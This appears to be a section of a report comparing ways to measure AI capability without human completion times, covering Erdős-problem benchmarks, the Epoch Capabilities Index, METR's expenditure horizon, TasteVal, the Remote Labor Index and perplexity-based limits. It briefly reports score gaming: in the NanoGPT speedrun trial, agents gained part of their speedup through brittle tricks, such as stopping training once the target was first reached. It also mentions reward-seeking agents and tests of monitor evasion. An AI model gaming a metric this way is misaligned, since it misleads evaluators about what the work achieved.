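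The 9.3% is only a rough success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the 372 are "result families", which group related papers, and OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough. A family might answer several of the original questions or only part of one, and OpenAI may have left some solutions unpublished.

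Even an exact success rate would not give a time horizon. Suppose all 4,000 problems take people equally long and the model's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.6's. A 9.3% success rate then means the problems are about 47 times as long as the model's horizon. The horizon is about 42 hours if the problems take people one working year, and about 420 hours if they take ten. The AI results fit both equally well, because multiplying the human times and the horizon by the same factor leaves the predicted success rate unchanged.

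A list of the failures would still be valuable, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not released one. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that the company withheld computing times for individual problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model did not solve. With the full list, researchers could check whether the model did worse on problems that more people had attempted, or only on those in certain fields.

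Reports of solved problems alone can't answer such questions. When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, each on a problem that had seen no progress for at least a decade, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Ten solutions from ten attempts would show a very different ability from ten solutions from a thousand, but an announcement that lists only the solutions would look the same in both cases.

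Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems has no human completion times, but it reports every problem attempted, including the failures, so it gives a meaningful success rate for each model. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered both significant and difficult, and Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

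The figure is still imprecise. A model with a true success rate of 4.3% would have a 5% chance of solving none of the 68, so the zeros don't prove that the other models were worse than GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. The model solved three more problems, two of them in only one attempt out of three. Across all attempts, the successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including failures, the whole effort cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or more than $44,000 per solved problem.

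## Measuring AI without a human completion time

An evaluator without human completion times can still report a success rate, as Epoch AI does for Erdős problems. But the rate applies only to that set of problems, and it is no longer useful once AI systems solve nearly all of them. Other measures are meant to be more informative, and they either use only AI results or compare AI with people on cost, quality or judgement.

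### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) develops the method and applies it to around 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The method resembles item-response theory, but uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its result on each task. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has the same form as BRIDGE's, but with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark instead of each task. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

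Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models were tested on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. The second benchmark is then about 20 points harder. If another model was tested only on the second and scored 50%, it is about 20 points more capable than the first model, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the first benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability.

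Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had then roughly tied it. Like other item-response scores, these have meaning only relative to other scores on the same scale, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On a particular benchmark, a five-point gain corresponds to a specific change in predicted score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 169 to 174 raises the predicted score from 87% to 91% on WeirdML and from 99.3% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI. Neither increase would help an employer decide what work to give the model.

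Converting the index into hours requires human times from another source. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, which would make its horizon about 14 times as long. Multiplying GPT-5's horizon by 14 gives 32 hours using METR's 2025 suite and 50 hours using the January 2026 suite. Both are close to the horizon of one working week in recent reports on GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is encouraging, but the conversion extrapolates far beyond GPT-5, and the reported figure relies mostly on estimated times.

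The index is more useful for tracking the pace of progress, because a ratio of two rates doesn't depend on where Epoch AI set 130 and 150 on the scale. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison still treats equal gains in points as equal progress, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores also require.

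A single index also hides differences between kinds of work, so a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Developers can raise a score by training for the benchmarks. Adding new results can change old scores, so comparisons between models should use values from the same update.

### Finding the budget at which people do better

Time horizons don't measure how much an AI system cost to run. Ord has warned that if costs grow faster than horizons, part of METR's trend reflects higher spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replies that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen.

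In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and people would improve a result by the same amount. Agents usually make quick gains and then slow down, so they are better value than people only below this budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The next improvement has no human completion time because nobody has achieved it yet, but past improvements give some idea of its cost.

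METR had to estimate even those past costs. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The AI's estimates for the contributors' six records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, which raised the overall figure to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

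The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR used the contributors' memories to correct the AI's estimates. The correction factor's 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone would put the cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. Neither method counts the earlier research that inspired some of the records.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest. For $3,300, it achieved about a 1.3% speedup, the same as that amount would buy from people. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

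| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost, GPT-5.5 is ahead. Opus 4.8's highest horizon also exceeds the $10,000 limit for a run. The results therefore support the conclusion that these agents had contributed little compared with people, but not a precise dollar figure. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

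The method suits problems with a clear numerical goal, steady progress and cheap checking. It measures agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much they help a human researcher. It also fails if an agent does better than people at every budget, because there is no crossing point. METR (2026) points out in a catalogue of capability measures that evaluators can still compare what people and the agent each spend to reach a fixed score, provided somebody has reached it. If people need $5,000 and the agent needs $500, the ratio is ten, whether or not their scores are ever equal at the same budget.

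### Comparing AI with the best expert

*TasteVal* uses a ratio of this kind, with computing time in place of money. Experts and AI models each have 40 hours on one graphics processor to get the best result they can on an AI research problem. The best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks is the baseline. If a model reaches that expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 2. If the expert's final score is better than the model's, the researchers reverse the calculation and use the time the expert took to reach the model's final score.

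Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours.

As in RE-Bench, the fixed budget avoids unfinished attempts, but the researchers still have to find strong experts. With 24 experts across eight tasks, each task had three on average, and the best of three is easier to beat than the best of ten. If experts' efficiency varied as much as METR's baseliners' completion times do, ten experts per task would raise the baseline by a factor of about 1.7 and lower Opus 5.5's multiplier to about 1.3. However, Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, so a comparison at equal cost would have favoured it much more.

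The choice of measure also determines whether progress seems to be speeding up. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The same models' final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. Both trends can be correct because scores rise slowly late in a run. If an expert's score improves by only 10% between hours 20 and 40, a model that reaches the expert's 40-hour score by hour 20 has a multiplier of 2, though its score is only 10% higher than the expert's at hour 20.

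Another problem is that the multiplier for a model far above the best expert depends only on how quickly the model passed the expert's score. The researchers therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the results into expert units. This extends the scale past human performance, but each further step compares one model with another.

All eight tasks have a clear score that participants can check as they work. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the model or expert submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. Beating the experts on these tasks therefore shows that a model can choose and combine known methods well, but not whether it can invent new ones.

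### Comparing AI with finished work and expert judgement

For ordinary paid work, evaluators can compare an AI's work directly with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent in October 2025 met it on 2.5%.

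The index needs a finished human product and a fair judge, but no record of how long the product took to make. Clients can easily understand the result, but 100% is the wrong standard for matching human performance. If two equally skilled freelancers did every project and judges never declared a tie, each would win half the time. A second freelancer's score would be a better comparison for the 41.3% than 100% is.

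Success rates also make the size of an improvement hard to judge. The rise from 2.5% to 21% is slightly smaller in percentage points than the rise from 21% to 41.3%, but it multiplied the odds of success by about ten, compared with less than three for the later rise. The index will saturate as scores approach 100%, like any other benchmark. It also can't include work that no professional has delivered.

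Some research produces nothing that anyone can check quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test from *TasteVal*, scores models by how often they agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%. The method can show that a model's judgement is worse than people's but not that it is better, because a model loses marks each time it correctly disagrees with the researchers.

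### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in text that developers kept out of its training. It requires no human attempts or human judges. Developers usually report its logarithm, the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

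In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens.

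Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't claim to know which ones. Nobody predicted what earlier models could do at a given loss, so measuring loss can't replace testing the finished system.

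Even the size of an improvement is unclear, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.3, the same drop would remove about a quarter.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and objected to loss as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining has taught it to predict text but before reinforcement learning has rewarded it for completing tasks. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives figures that Kaplan used to show how much this measure leaves out.

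| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's version of the index includes many internal benchmarks, and scores from that version aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Comparisons within the table aren't affected.

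METR's results support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But GPT-5, which came between them, had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and Kaplan's figures show that such omissions can reverse the ranking of two models.

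Kaplan also warns that a limit would encourage developers to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to pursue scores instead of the intended goal. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of different companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from its internal code. Perplexity is therefore most useful for tracking pretraining within one company. For limits on finished systems, Kaplan recommends combining tests run after training, such as the ECI, with other safeguards, including outside auditors and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

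### Choosing a measure

Human time is still the best choice for judging whether an AI can do a new job of known length. According to METR's catalogue, a stable time horizon would let evaluators predict an AI's performance on a task without testing it on that task. For example, a manager who knows that a programming job takes a new contractor three hours can use METR's curve to estimate the AI's rough chance of success, but can't get that estimate from an ECI score of 174. The estimate is reliable only if the job is similar in kind and length to the tasks used to fit the curve.

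| Question | Measure | Human information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do a new job of known length? | Time horizon | Completion times for similar tasks | Few measured times beyond a working day |
| Which AI is more capable overall, and is progress speeding up? | Epoch Capabilities Index | None beyond the benchmarks' answers and scoring | Points have no everyday meaning |
| At what budget do people become better value? | Expenditure horizon | Cost of human progress on the same problem | Very sensitive to that cost |
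| Does AI beat experts under equal limits? | Compute multiplier, as in *TasteVal* | Expert attempts with a fixed budget | Depends on which experts took part |
| Is AI's work as good as a professional's? | Remote Labor Index | Finished work and judges | Saturates once AI matches people |
| Does AI share experts' judgement where nobody can check the answer? | Agreement rate, as in *TASTE* | Experts' preferences | Can't reward better judgement than theirs |
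| Is one company's pretraining improving? | Perplexity | None beyond the text | Omits gains from later training |
| Can AI do what nobody has done? | Success rate on a published list of open problems | Evidence that people have tried | Some problems may be impossible |
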